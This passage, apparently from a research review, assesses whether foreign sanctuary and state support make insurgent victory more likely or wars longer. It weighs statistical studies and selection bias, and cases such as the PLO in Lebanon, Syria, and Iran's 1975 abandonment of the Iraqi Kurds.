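Palestinian guerrillas seem to have obtained sanctuary in Lebanon through their own strength, because the state was too weak to remove them. In November 1969, after clashes between the guerrillas and the Lebanese army, the army's commander signed an agreement in Cairo that allowed the guerrillas to operate from Lebanese territory. Lebanon had little choice but to give this formal consent.

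Jordan, which had a stronger army than Lebanon, fought the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1970 and 1971 and drove it out, and many of the fighters moved to Lebanon. The same organisation lost one refuge and kept another within about two years. The main difference was the host, so the strength that secures a refuge is strength relative to the host's army. That may be a poor guide to how the group will do against its real enemy, since the PLO was too strong for Lebanon to expel but far too weak to defeat Israel.

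How much reverse causation can inflate the success rate of insurgents with sanctuary depends on how strong a group must be to hold a refuge. If it had to be strong enough to beat the incumbent government, groups with sanctuary would win more often even if sanctuary did nothing for them. That advantage is smaller if a group needs only enough strength to defy a weak neighbouring state.

Refuge may also have made the PLO stronger, because the fighters who came from Jordan had just lost a war and had a decade in Lebanon to rebuild. Their presence further weakened the Lebanese state and helped cause the civil war that began in 1975, so by then they were partly responsible for the state's inability to remove them. Syrian troops entered Lebanon the following year, which gave a stronger state with its own interests influence over whether the refuge lasted.

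Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and forced the PLO's leadership and fighters out of Beirut. Byman and colleagues blame the PLO's poor performance against the Israeli army on years of comfortable sanctuary, which they think made it less self-reliant. That may have contributed, but the Israeli army was so much stronger that it would probably have beaten a more self-reliant PLO as well.

### Neighbours, borders and the length of wars

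Case histories can't show how common each pattern is. Salehyan tried to measure the effect of foreign bases across civil wars between 1952 and 1999, using a low threshold of 25 deaths. For each year of war, he recorded whether the rebels made no, limited or extensive use of foreign territory, and estimated the chance that the war would continue for another year. For a war in its first year, that chance was 77% without foreign bases, 89% with limited use and 95% with extensive use. If those chances stayed constant, the wars would last about 4, 9 and 20 years on average.

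The estimates adjust for population, income, type of government, ethnic divisions and how long the war had already lasted, but not for the strength of the rebels or for arms and money from abroad. Groups strong enough both to hold a foreign base and to fight on for years would produce the same figures even if the bases had no effect. Salehyan compares each year's fighting with the previous year's bases. He uses the previous year for a technical reason, since he had data on bases only for years of war. Doing so does little to separate cause from effect, because the value for bases is almost the same from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.95.

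Salehyan's evidence from neighbouring countries is less open to this objection, because rebels have little say in who their country's neighbours are. He asked whether war was more likely, or lasted longer, next to countries where rebels could easily find refuge. Having a rival state next door raised the estimated chance that a war would continue from 78% to 83%, although that estimate is imprecise. Having 100,000 refugees in neighbouring countries raised it to 86%. A civil war next door, which he used as a sign that the neighbour was too weak to expel foreign rebels, raised the yearly risk of a new war from 1.5% to 3% but had no clear effect on how long wars lasted.

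Each of these conditions also affects rebels in ways other than offering them refuge. A rival neighbour may send weapons or tie down the government's troops. Refugees may help cause war, but war also produces refugees, and a brutal war that was going to last anyway may drive more people out. Salehyan uses the previous year's refugee numbers to reduce this problem. In the published article, *Transnational Rebels* (2007), he reaches similar conclusions about neighbours and bases but concedes that such relationships are hard to disentangle and need data over intervals shorter than a year. The findings on refugees also differ between the two works. In the dissertation, refugees prolonged wars most clearly when they were in rival states, while the article reports no significant results from dividing refugees by type of host.

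A test on ethnic minorities comes closer to separating the effect of sanctuary from the rebels' own strength, because most minorities lived where they do long before any rebellion. Salehyan compared minorities concentrated along an international border with all others, using data recorded every five years from 1980 to 2000. Some anti-government violence occurred in 42% of the observations of border groups and 17% of the others. The link held after he adjusted for kin in other countries, geographic concentration, economic discrimination and the level of democracy.

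Minorities on a border rebel much more often than minorities elsewhere, which is reasonable evidence that access to foreign territory helps rebellions start. The claim that strong insurgents obtain sanctuary does not explain this pattern. Border regions are also often far from the capital and hard to police, which would encourage rebellion even if the frontier were sealed, but this probably does not account for the whole difference.

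### How a haven can expose a group

Sanctuary also has dangers. In *Rebels Without Borders*, Salehyan (2009) stresses that insurgencies cause disputes between states, and a host under pressure may decide that sheltering insurgents is no longer worth the trouble. In *A Blessing or a Curse*, Carter (2012) used new data on terrorist groups to test whether state sponsors help them survive. He found that sponsors' resources made groups better able to maintain themselves internally, but when a sponsor gave a group a safe haven, the target state was more likely to destroy it by force.

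A haven can gather leaders, recruits and supplies in a place the enemy can find. It also makes the host a target. Byman and colleagues describe Israeli attacks on targets in Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and even Tunisia in response to Palestinian groups based abroad. A host that wants such attacks to stop can restrict the group, expel it or tell the enemy where it is. Che Guevara advised guerrillas on foreign soil to behave as though they were in a hostile camp, even if the government was friendly.

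Selection could bias Carter's result in either direction. If sponsors preferred to shelter capable groups, those groups should have been harder to destroy, and the real danger of a haven would be greater than it appears in his data. But groups also seek shelter because an enemy is closing in. Their higher risk of destruction might then come from the pursuit that drove them abroad rather than from the haven itself. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to know how hard the target state was pursuing each group before it had a haven.

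Carter's finding is compatible with Salehyan's because Carter studied how long individual terrorist groups survive, while Salehyan studied how long wars last. Many of Carter's groups are much smaller than insurgencies, and a war can continue after one of the groups fighting it has disappeared. Together, the two results still make it risky to assume that sanctuary protects every group that has it.

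### Refuge that no host chose to give

Looking at involuntary sanctuary avoids the problem of hosts picking promising rebels, because the host would expel the group if it could. Such a host is probably not arming the group either. In the RAND data, insurgents with involuntary sanctuary won three of six decided wars, compared with 20 of 32 for those with voluntary sanctuary and three of 16 for those with none.

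Connable and Libicki note that insurgents with involuntary sanctuary did no better than average. They suggest that sanctuary may matter less as a safe place than as a sign of broader and more valuable state support. But most of the insurgents in that comparison had voluntary sanctuary, and their victories raise the average win rate to nearly one in two. Insurgents with involuntary sanctuary did much better than those with none, as one would expect if a safe place had some value of its own.

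Six wars are far too few to decide between these readings. Even if sanctuary made no difference, an advantage at least as large as the one observed over insurgents without sanctuary would arise by chance about one time in six.

The groups also differed in other ways. Of the 14 insurgencies with involuntary sanctuary, including those without a clear winner, five had no outside support and three had only limited support. Insurgents without a sponsor won three of 21 decided wars, so this group was at a disadvantage unrelated to sanctuary. Connable and Libicki add that insurgents whose hosts don't want them may have to live in remote jungle or mountains, where poor supply lines can limit an insurgency's growth. Both differences would make sanctuary look less useful than it is.

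Other differences work in the opposite direction. Weak states often border each other, so insurgents whose host can't control its territory may be fighting a government that can't control its own. Whether a host is too weak to expel a group also depends on the group's strength, as the PLO's different fortunes in Jordan and Lebanon show. Classifying a sanctuary as involuntary therefore removes the effect of the host's preferences from the comparison, but leaves some of the effect of the rebels' strength.

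The distinction between hosts that are unwilling to remove insurgents and hosts that are unable to is often blurred. Arsenault and Bacon classify havens by whether the host wants to remove a particular group and whether it has the specific capabilities to do so. They treat Pakistan as home to several havens, since it may be unwilling to act against one group and unable to act against another. Governments can also change their minds or disagree internally. Connable and Libicki describe how Syria supported, allowed, overlooked and obstructed foreign fighters on their way to Iraq at different times between 2003 and 2009.

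A cleaner test would look at insurgents who were already fighting when a neighbouring state collapsed for unrelated reasons. They would gain a refuge without having to be strong enough to seize it or promising enough for a government to offer it. Salehyan roughly approximates this test by comparing countries with and without a civil war next door. He finds no clear effect on how long wars last, which is some evidence against a large benefit from weak hosts.

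### Surviving and winning

Even if sanctuary prolongs wars, it may not help insurgents win them. Suppose insurgents without sanctuary have a 5% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing each year. Their wars last five years on average, and they win a quarter of them. If sanctuary halves their yearly chance of losing and changes nothing else, their wars last eight years on average and they win 40%. But sanctuary might also halve their yearly chance of winning, because fighters who are safe abroad do less damage at home. Their wars would then last ten years on average, and they would still win only a quarter.

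Salehyan finds that wars last longer when rebels have foreign bases. This is consistent both with sanctuary making rebels stronger and with stronger rebels being more likely to obtain sanctuary. Part of his explanation is that governments find it hard to assess the capabilities of rebels abroad or trust their promises to stop fighting, so negotiations are more likely to fail. This could prolong a war even if sanctuary did not make rebels stronger.

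His way of counting wars also makes the results less informative about victory. He merges rounds of fighting over the same issue if they are three years or less apart, which can hide an insurgent victory within a longer war. Nicaragua, for example, appears as one war from 1978 to 1989, although the Sandinistas overthrew the government in 1979 and then fought against a new rebellion by the Contras, who had bases in Honduras and Costa Rica.

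The RAND data give no sign that insurgents are more likely to win the longer they last. Insurgents won 26 of the 54 decided wars, but only 13 of the 30 that lasted more than ten years and three of the ten that lasted more than 20. The last figure rests on very few cases, and the longest wars may be those in which neither side was ever close to winning.

The Tamil Tigers had a haven among fellow Tamils in India in their early years, and by 2002 they had won control of a semi-autonomous zone, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed their military wing in 2009. In Iraq, al-Qaeda's local branch had routes into Syria but still lost its hold on Anbar province in 2007 and 2008, after American troops and tribal militias had forced it out of its bases inside the country. Connable and Libicki link its defeat much more closely to the loss of those internal bases than to events in Syria.

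Survival helps insurgents more when their enemy can go home. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, almost 20 years after fleeing to Pakistan, as American forces were completing their withdrawal. Refuge helped them survive until the American army left, though it did not enable them to defeat that army. Against an incumbent with nowhere to withdraw to, the same refuge might only have prolonged the war.

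## Statistical studies that adjust for rebel strength

To compare supported and unsupported rebels more fairly, statistical studies adjust for recorded differences between them, most importantly in rebel strength. Several find that foreign military help makes a rebel victory more likely, and several find that it makes wars longer. Selection could still account for part of both results, because the adjustments depend on the quality of the records.

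### What each method does about selection

Most of these studies use some form of regression. The simplest version is one equation:

*chance of winning = a + b × support + c × strength*

Support counts as 1 if a group has it and 0 if not, and strength counts as 1 for strong groups and 0 for weak ones. The researcher looks for the values of a, b and c that best fit the data. In case C of the invented example, a would be 10%, the win rate of weak groups without support. Support would add 20 percentage points (b) and strength would add 50 (c). Real studies use a version of this model that keeps the predicted chance of winning between 0 and 100%, and they add terms for factors such as national income and population.

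If the researcher leaves strength out of the equation, b includes part of the effect of strength. The error is c multiplied by the difference between the share of strong groups among supported groups and the share among unsupported groups. In case A, the shares were 80% and 20%, so the error is 50 × 0.6 = 30 points, which is the whole apparent effect. Putting strength into the equation removes this error, but the same formula applies to every other omitted difference that affects who wins, including those nobody recorded.

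Matching uses the same information to pair each supported group with an unsupported group of similar strength, aims and circumstances. The researcher compares the two groups in each pair and drops any group that has no counterpart. This avoids guessing how a very strong group would have done without support when the data contain no unsupported group that strong. Matching does not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the result applies only to the kinds of group that could be matched.

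A selection model adds a second equation that predicts which groups get support. It allows for unrecorded qualities, such as good leadership, that both attract sponsors and help win wars, and it estimates how strongly the unrecorded influences on getting support are correlated with those on winning. Good leadership and effective support would both make supported groups win more often. Researchers can separate the two effects only by assuming that the unrecorded influences follow a particular statistical distribution, or by using a variable that affects who gets support but has no other influence on who wins.

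An instrument is something that affects whether rebels receive foreign support but is unrelated to their strength, such as the date of an election in the sponsor country. Suppose that elections raise the share of rebel groups with support from 40% to 60%, and that the groups' win rate rises from 31% to 35%. If elections affect the rebels only through support, then 20 points more support produced 4 points more victories, so support adds 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percentage points, to a group's chance of winning. Rebel strength does not distort this estimate because it is unrelated to when the election is held. But the method is fragile, because even a small effect of elections through some other route can cause a large error. If such an effect added 2 points to the win rate, the true effect of support would be 10 points, half the estimate.

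### When researchers measure strength too late

Adjusting for rebel strength can remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure, because much of the purpose of foreign support is to make rebels stronger.

Suppose a lottery decides which 100 of 200 groups get support, so there is no selection. Each half has 50 strong groups and 50 weak ones, and as before the strong ones win 60% of the time and the weak ones 10%. Without support, each half would win 35% of its wars. Support turns 20 weak groups into strong ones, so the supported half has 70 strong groups and 30 weak ones and wins 45% of its wars, 10 points more than it would have won without support. A researcher who measures strength at the end of the war and compares groups of equal strength will find the same win rate with and without support, and conclude that support has no effect.

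The adjusted result can have the wrong sign. Suppose the 20 groups that became strong through support win only 35% of the time, because they lack the local following that made the others strong. Support then raises the supported half's win rate by 5 points, to 40%. But the 70 supported groups recorded as strong win only 53% of the time, compared with 60% for unsupported strong groups, so support appears to harm strong rebels.

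Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015), in *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, propose a theory under which this problem would be severe. They argue that weapons, money and training help rebels by giving them larger forces and more secure shelter, which then determine how the war ends. They tested the second half of the argument on 1,928 observations from 1975 to 2014, each covering one year of fighting between a government and a rebel group. Secure shelter inside the country made an unfavourable outcome much less likely. A favourable outcome (victory or significant concessions) depended on both secure shelter and a larger force. These results held when they added foreign support to the model.

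They expected foreign support to have no strong effect of its own once the model included force size and shelter. Including both is a sensible way to find out whether troops and bases win wars. But if their theory is right, a small remaining effect of support would not show that support is useless, since it may have paid for the troops and the bases.

Researchers often cannot measure a rebel group's strength before foreign support arrives, though that would be the obvious remedy. About two thirds of the foreign-supported groups in Rubin and Malone's count had support before their conflicts were violent enough to enter most data sets, so even the earliest figures for their strength may already reflect foreign help.

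Sponsors tend to give support in rounds. A group's strength in its third year partly reflects the support it received in the first two, and it also affects whether a sponsor sends more in the fourth. An ordinary regression that omits this strength is biased by selection, while one that includes it hides part of the effect of the earlier support. Statistical methods that reweight each year's observations can avoid both problems, but they need good yearly records of both strength and support.

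### Troop numbers as a measure of strength

Even a troop count from the right year may be a poor measure of rebel strength. Siegel uses troop numbers to adjust for strength, and cites the MPS in Chad, which had only 3,750 troops, to show that groups trying to overthrow a government are not always strong. The MPS overthrew the government in 1990. A regression that used troop numbers would treat it as a weak group that won and, if it had a sponsor, would attribute much of its success to the sponsor. But the MPS may have been strong in ways that troop numbers don't measure, or the government may have been close to collapse.

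Comparing the rebels' numbers with the government's whole army can also mislead, because most governments commit only part of their army to any one insurgency. India has between 1.3 and 3.3 million soldiers, depending on how one counts reserves, but Aronson and colleagues estimate that it commits only 15,000 to 100,000 of them to any particular conflict. Rebels who look hopelessly outnumbered by the whole army may be fairly well matched with the troops sent to fight them. Aronson and colleagues therefore estimated the forces that each side committed in each year. They filled gaps by extending the nearest known figures, which can blur changes around the time that support arrived.

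Even small errors of this kind can leave much of the bias in place. In case A, support has no effect and the raw gap is 30 points. If a researcher adjusts for strength with a measure that classifies 80% of groups correctly, which would be good for clandestine organisations, supported groups recorded as strong win 57% of the time and unsupported ones 35%. Among groups recorded as weak, the figures are 35% and 13%. A false effect of 22 points remains in both comparisons. The adjustment removes only about a quarter of the error, although the researcher would correctly report having controlled for rebel strength.

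### Foreign troops and who wins

Studies of who wins agree more about the effect of helping rebels than about the effect of helping governments. Earlier work had found that military intervention for rebels made a rebel victory more likely, but found little sign that intervention for governments helped them. Gent argued in *Going in When It Counts* (2008) that help to governments looks ineffective because it goes to underdogs, namely governments facing strong rebels.

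Sullivan and Karreth (2015), in *The conditional impact of military intervention on internal armed conflict outcomes*, argue that armed intervention helps only a side whose main problem is a lack of conventional fighting power. Most rebels have that problem, but a government fighting guerrillas usually has plenty of firepower and can't find the guerrillas. They analysed internal conflicts from 1945 to 2010 and found that direct intervention on the rebels' side had large and robust effects on the outcome. Intervention for the government improved its chances only when the rebels' fighting capacity matched or exceeded the government's.

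Sullivan and Karreth found that foreign help benefited governments only against strong rebels. If selection were the only reason such help looked useless, comparing governments that faced equally strong rebels should reveal a benefit whether those rebels were weak or strong. The result favours Sullivan and Karreth's explanation over Gent's, but it doesn't settle the matter, because governments facing weak rebels usually win anyway and foreign help can't improve their record by much.

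For rebels, the result is good evidence that foreign troops are associated with victory even after some adjustment for circumstances. Troops could raise rebels' chances considerably, since *Civil War Termination* reports that rebels took power in only about one in four of the wars fought over central government since 1955, and governments defeated them more than twice as often. But sending troops is the most expensive and visible form of support, so states have more reason to be selective about it than about shipping rifles. If states commit troops mainly when they expect to win quickly, some of the large effect reflects good judgement about which wars were winnable.

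In the 1997 war in the Republic of the Congo, Angola supported the rebel leader Denis Sassou-Nguesso, while President Pascal Lissouba relied on France and several states in the region. *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (Han and Keskin 2025) notes that the war was decided within months once the foreign sponsors became directly involved. Angola may have caused the rebel victory, or it may have joined a side that was about to win. A statistical model cannot distinguish these possibilities unless the data include how the fighting stood just before the intervention.

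The same doubt applies to *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process* (Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce, 2008), which covers a much longer period, from 1816 to 1997. It uses a competing-risks model, which estimates separately how intervention affects the chance that an ongoing war will end in a government victory, a rebel victory or a negotiated settlement. The study found that the supported side won sooner. This could be because foreign help speeds up victory, or because foreign states wait to intervene until victory is near.

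In *Teaching from experience*, Keels, Benson and Widmeier (2020) studied training in conflicts between 1975 and 2010. They found that rebels trained by people who had fought a successful rebellion had better outcomes than rebels who had no training or whose trainers lacked that experience. Comparing groups with experienced and inexperienced trainers is useful because all of them had a foreign state willing to train them, so they should differ less than supported and unsupported groups do. Some selection remains, since former rebels may recognise promising movements and promising movements may seek them out. Still, it would be a little surprising for the trainers' experience to matter if support had no effect of its own.

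These findings about troops and training say less about weapons, money and refuge, which are easier to give to a group with poor prospects.

### How support can bring longer wars and more rebel victories

A second group of studies examines how long wars last, and these tend to link foreign support to longer wars. Regan (2002) used monthly data on 150 internal conflicts between 1944 and 1999 and, according to Malis and colleagues, found that intervention of any type, for either side, tended to make a war less likely to end in the following month. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, found that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and guns. They argue that because rebels can spend money on anything, a government can't easily tell how much fighting power that money will buy. A government that is unsure how strong its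 enemy has become may prefer to fight on rather than settle.

This can be consistent with the finding that support helps rebels win. Balch-Lindsay and colleagues found both patterns in the same wars. Intervention for either side shortened the time to that side's victory and lengthened the time to a negotiated settlement. If the effect on settlements is larger, wars last longer and the supported side still wins more of them.

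Suppose that in each year of a war without foreign support, the rebels have a 3% chance of winning, the government has a 12% chance and the two sides have a 10% chance of settling. The war has a 25% chance of ending each year, so it lasts four years on average, and the rebels win 12% of such wars. Support raises the rebels' yearly chance to 5%, lowers the chance of a settlement to 4% and doesn't change the government's chance. The war then has a 21% chance of ending each year and lasts nearly five years on average, but the rebels win 24% of such wars, twice the share they win without support.

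Support may also prolong a war by saving rebels from an early defeat. Siegel points out that groups trying to overthrow a government often have to concentrate their forces, so the government can destroy many of them at once. Siegel finds that support lengthens these wars when a state stronger than the government supplies troops, heavy weapons or military training. Separatist wars last longer when a state about as strong as the government sends money, light weapons or other modest help. In wars to overthrow a government, the same support could lengthen the fighting and allow some rebels to win who would otherwise have been crushed.

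Like the RAND data, the data that Aronson and colleagues collected do not suggest that lasting longer is enough for rebels to succeed. Among insurgencies that survived their first year, the length of the war was unrelated to how well it ended for the rebels. Support that helps rebels attack is more likely to lead to a decisive outcome than support that only helps them hide.

Selection also affects studies of war duration, because a war that is hard to end gives more foreign states time to join. Han and Keskin studied civil wars between 1975 and 2017 and counted pairs of foreign states that supported opposite sides. Each additional pair was associated with a reduction of about 7% in the rate at which wars ended. The reduction was about 31% for a pair of states that were already rivals and 8% for a pair that were not. Rival sponsors may well make peace harder to reach, but they may also be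 drawn to wars over the most valuable or divisive stakes, which would have lasted longer than others even without them. Control variables can correct for this only if they measure those stakes.

Whether foreign intervention counts as a failure depends partly on the outcome measured. Malis and colleagues review a large literature in which intervention mostly fails, but much of it judges intervention by whether wars became shorter or less violent. They suggest that some sponsors may want their side to win even if the war lasts longer. By that standard, the results of Balch-Lindsay and colleagues count as a success for the sponsors.

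### What the records of support leave out

Much of the recent work relies on the External Support Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that records armed conflicts. The original version covers 168 conflicts between 1975 and 2009 and lists who supported whom in each year. It distinguishes ten types of support, including troops, weapons, training, money, intelligence and access to territory. It does not record how much of each type a group received, so a few crates of rifles and a steady supply of arms for a whole army can be coded the same way.

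Aronson and colleagues used these records to score each group by how many of three types of support it received: weapons, materials and funding. A group with small amounts of all three therefore scores higher than one with an enormous supply of weapons alone. If only large amounts of support win wars, averaging over large and small amounts will understate the effect of the large ones.

Secret support causes other errors. If researchers miss some of it at random, and record some that never existed, the estimated effect shrinks. Suppose support adds 20 percentage points to a group's chance of success, but one in five groups recorded as supported had none, and one in five recorded as unsupported secretly had some. The recorded groups would then differ by only 12 points. Malis and colleagues doubt that the errors are random. Secret support may be more likely to be recorded when it succeeds, which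 would make its effect look larger, or when it fails badly enough to cause a scandal, which would make its effect look smaller.

Studying one type of support at a time can also mislead, since a state that does not send troops may send weapons instead. Some rebels without foreign troops will then have foreign weapons, so the effect of troops will look smaller than it would in a comparison with rebels who had no foreign help. The large effect Sullivan and Karreth found could therefore understate the value of having a sponsor, even if selection biases it upward.

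Foreign support is now so common that researchers have trouble finding wars without it. Han and Keskin count foreign intervention in 145 of 187 civil war episodes between 1975 and 2017, leaving only 42 without any. Both sides had foreign support in 66 of the 145. Researchers can add unsupported rebels from wars in which only the government received support, but those rebels faced an opponent with outside help. Matching in particular will depend on a handful of unsupported groups, each compared with several supported ones.

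The records also miss any effect that the expectation of support has before a war starts. Gibilisco and Montero (2019), whose study Malis and colleagues discuss, tried to account for such expectations by modelling the decisions to rebel and to intervene together. They concluded that civil conflict would have been substantially more likely to break out if the five major powers had committed never to intervene.

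### Possible instruments for aid to rebels

An instrument would avoid many of these problems, and researchers have found good ones for other kinds of foreign involvement. Malis and colleagues describe studies that use the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council, whose holder can temporarily steer more peacekeepers towards its own region for reasons unrelated to how any particular war is going. Other studies use a rounding rule in a formula that affected which Vietnamese hamlets the US Air Force bombed. Nobody has a comparable rule for support to rebels, because states don't distribute weapons to them by formula or rotation.

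American domestic politics is a possible instrument for aid to rebels, but a poor one. Albornoz and Hauk (2014) reasoned that Republican presidents and presidents with poor prospects of re-election have more to gain from intervening abroad, and found more civil conflict in the world under such presidents. This suggests that intervention has some effect on whether conflicts happen. But the same presidents may also send more help to governments, and their other foreign policies can affect who wins. If they change which wars break out, the wars fought under them are also not comparable with other wars.

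Rivalry with a neighbour could also be used to estimate the effect of foreign support, but it can affect a government in ways other than arming its rebels. Malis and colleagues report that Lee (2018) found governments had weaker control over provinces that bordered a rival state. Lee treats this as evidence of foreign interference in general, including kinds that nobody recorded, so comparing provinces by whether they border a rival can't isolate the effect of arms or refuge.

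*Forever wars* looks for a cause of support in the sponsor's domestic politics. Among interventions on behalf of governments between 1975 and 2009, it finds that sponsors were less likely to end support early when opposing parties controlled their executive and legislature. The explanation is that leaders don't want to give their opponents in the legislature a withdrawal to exploit. This is the most promising idea of the three, because party control of a foreign legislature has little to do with the quality of the troops fighting the war. But the study concerns aid to governments, and the pattern might not hold for rebels, whose sponsors often keep their role secret. Voters may also have elected a hostile legislature because the war was going badly.

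None of these is a convincing instrument for aid to rebels. Han and Keskin's recent work with the UCDP data relies on control variables, like most earlier work. The remaining option is to study cases in which a sponsor stopped its aid because of events at home.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Without an instrument, a researcher can at least calculate how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to produce a reported effect. To do this, the researcher sets the bias in the formula for omitted-variable bias equal to the reported effect and solves for the strength of the omitted variable.

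Salehyan's estimate of how foreign bases prolong wars does not adjust for rebel strength. In that estimate, extensive use of bases raised the chance that a war in its first year would continue from 77% to 95%, an increase of 18 points. Suppose that the wars of strong groups are 30 points more likely to continue than those of weak groups. Strength would then account for the whole increase if the share of strong groups was 60 points higher among those with bases, because 30 × 0.6 = 18. That difference in shares is large, but no larger than the one in case A. If strength raises the chance of continuation by less than 30 points, even a larger difference in shares might not be enough.

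The same test can be applied to wins. In Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents without a sponsor won three of 21 decided wars, and the win rate for state-backed insurgents was about 52 points higher. In the invented example, being strong added 50 points to a group's chance of winning. Even if every supported group had been strong and every unsupported group weak, strength would explain slightly less than the full gap.

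A more powerful hidden factor could explain the observed gap, but only if sponsors were remarkably good at spotting winners and left almost none of them without help. Such a factor would combine everything that might matter, such as strong rebels, a weak government and good leadership, and a war would count as favourable if the rebels had most of these on their side. If insurgents won 85% of favourable wars and 10% of the others, with or without support, then about 76% of supported insurgents and only 6% of unsupported ones would have to be in favourable wars to produce the gap. The evidence on whom sponsors choose does not suggest that they are this discerning, and some of them support rebels they expect to lose.

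Selection could explain half of the gap much more easily. With the same win rates, this would require only that 60% of supported insurgents and 25% of unsupported ones fight in favourable wars. Chance may also account for some of the gap. Three victories in 21 wars are compatible with a true win rate from about 3% to 36%. At 36%, the gap would shrink to about 30 points, which is what case A produced when support had no effect.

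Selection alone would have to be improbably strong to explain the whole gap in win rates, but more ordinary selection combined with chance outcomes in a few wars could explain it. Support probably caused some of the gap, and the studies of foreign troops make that more credible. A true effect of half the raw gap or less would not be surprising.

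## Cases in which the sponsor cut off support

When a sponsor stops helping rebels in the middle of a war, the rebels' later performance is evidence of how much the help mattered only if the sponsor stopped for reasons unrelated to how the rebels were doing.

A few cut-offs nearly meet that condition, and in those cases rebels who depended heavily on one neighbour collapsed within weeks or months. Most others are harder to interpret because they followed setbacks, were incomplete, or came when the government was losing its own sponsor.

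Even an ideal cut-off measures the effect of losing support, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. Rebels who have built their defences around a sponsor's artillery may collapse when they lose it, but without it they would have fought differently from the start. A sponsor may also close its border when it stops its aid, which leaves the rebels worse off than if it had never been involved. But rebels who lose a sponsor can keep its weapons and training for years.

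### Nineteen of 22 against two of ten

In the RAND data, state-backed insurgents won 19 of 22 decided wars when their support lasted and 2 of 10 when it ended.

| | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed outcome | Ongoing in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Support ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Connable and Libicki call the effect of withdrawing support one of their most statistically robust findings. If cut-offs were unrelated to outcomes, a contrast at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 1,800 times. But a test against chance cannot show whether the cut-offs led to defeat or sponsors withdrew because defeat was already approaching.

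They also write in their summary that withdrawal "typically leads to" an insurgency's defeat, which is too strong even as a description. Seven of the wars in which support ended had a mixed outcome, such as a stalemate or a negotiated settlement. Governments won only eight of the 17 finished wars in this group, though that is still a much larger share than the three of 27 they won where support lasted.

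Sponsors could produce the whole contrast by abandoning insurgents who are losing. Suppose that support makes no difference, so insurgents win 21 of the 32 decided wars and lose 11 whatever their sponsors do. If sponsors cut off eight of the 11 future losers and only two of the 21 future winners, insurgents win 19 of the 22 wars in which support continues and two of the ten in which it ends. Sponsors would find it very hard to predict outcomes this well before a war, but after five or ten years of fighting they can see how it is going. Selection could therefore explain more of this contrast than of the gap between rebels with and without a sponsor. The table also does not separate sponsors that left while the war was undecided from those that left in the last months of a lost war.

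Sponsors have more time to quit in longer wars, which creates a second bias. If a sponsor has a 5% chance of quitting each year, it will quit during about 10% of two-year wars and 64% of 20-year wars. Insurgents who win quickly are therefore likely to still have their sponsor at the end, whether or not they needed it. In the RAND data, half of the insurgent victories came within eight years, compared with about a third of the government victories.

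This second bias is small. Suppose that sponsors quit at random, with the same chance every year, and that support ended in 30% of decided wars. Given the war lengths that Connable and Libicki report, support would end in roughly 28% of the wars that insurgents won and 33% of those they lost. The actual figures for state-backed insurgents are 10% and 73%. The war lengths cover all insurgencies, and those with state backing may have won faster, but the shorter time that sponsors had to quit in winning wars would still explain only a small part of the difference. There is more serious doubt about why the sponsors left.

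### Why sponsors stop

Researchers long paid much more attention to why states begin to support rebels than to why they stop. *Turning off the Taps* (Karlén 2019) was the first statistical study of the second question across a large number of cases. Karlén's dissertation, *Sponsors of War*, reports that the causes of starting support and the causes of ending it are largely distinct. If so, Salehyan and colleagues' finding that moderately strong groups are the most likely to gain sponsors does not show which groups are most likely to lose them. Researchers would then have to adjust separately for why states chose certain rebels and why they later dropped some of them.

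Sponsors seem to cut off support partly because of how the war is going. Karlén (2018), in *Changing Commitments*, examined American aid to rebels in Nicaragua and Syria. He argues that sponsors reconsider their commitment after bad news and cut back when they blame the failure on their own actions. Because such cut-offs follow setbacks, they are a poor test of the aid's effect.

Cases in which a sponsor cut off support can be misleading, as Syria shows. In 2017 the Trump administration ended a CIA programme that had armed rebels against the Syrian government. According to a commentary by The Century Foundation, an American research institute, the rebels it supported in northern Syria were by then mostly playing a secondary role to two stronger Islamist groups, the Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham. Some had to put their weapons under the Islamists' protection or hand over part of their supplies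 as a toll, and the Nusra Front seized the stores of others. These groups were already weak before the cut-off, so it would be wrong to blame the cut-off for their weakness after 2017.

An offensive led by the Nusra Front's successor overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. A dataset that treats each war as a single case could therefore count Syria as a rebel victory after American support ended, although the groups that had lost that support did not lead the offensive. Other states had also supported Syrian rebels, and Turkey continued after the United States stopped.

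Karlén, in *Why Trump Ending Support to Syrian Rebels Might Actually be a Good Thing*, gives a reason why losing a sponsor might help some rebels. Rebels with a sponsor's resources need the local population less and become more likely to attack civilians. A group that loses its sponsor has to rely on local people again, which could strengthen it in the long run. But it would first have to survive the loss, and the groups in northern Syria had stronger armed rivals in the area.

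The Nicaraguan Contras survived the American ban on military aid in 1984, but this shows little about how they would have done without a sponsor. Officials in the Reagan administration kept them supplied with money from Saudi Arabia and from secret arms sales to Iran, and Congress approved military aid again in 1986. Without that replacement money, the ban would seem a better test of the effect of losing support, because it came from a dispute between Congress and the president.

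### Iran and the Iraqi Kurds, 1975

Iran's abandonment of the Iraqi Kurds comes closest among these cases to a cut-off for reasons unrelated to how the insurgents were doing. The Kurdish leader Mustafa Barzani had fought the Iraqi government on and off since 1961, and full-scale war resumed in spring 1974. By that winter, the Iraqi army had pushed his forces back towards the Iranian border, but they still held a front there with help from Iranian artillery and some Iranian troops.

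On 6 March 1975, the Shah of Iran and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, reached an agreement in Algiers. Iraq accepted a border along the deepest channel of the Shatt al-Arab river, as Iran had long demanded, and each side promised to stop infiltration across the frontier. Iran immediately ended its support for Mustafa Barzani's Kurdish rebellion in Iraq. Barzani gave up the fight before the end of the month, and tens of thousands of Kurds fled to Iran.

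The Shah wanted a river boundary, and he stopped supporting the Kurds once that support had helped him get it. He could have dropped them in exchange for the boundary however well they were fighting. This is close to the bargain in Qiu's model, in which a state supports rebels to get better terms from a rival.

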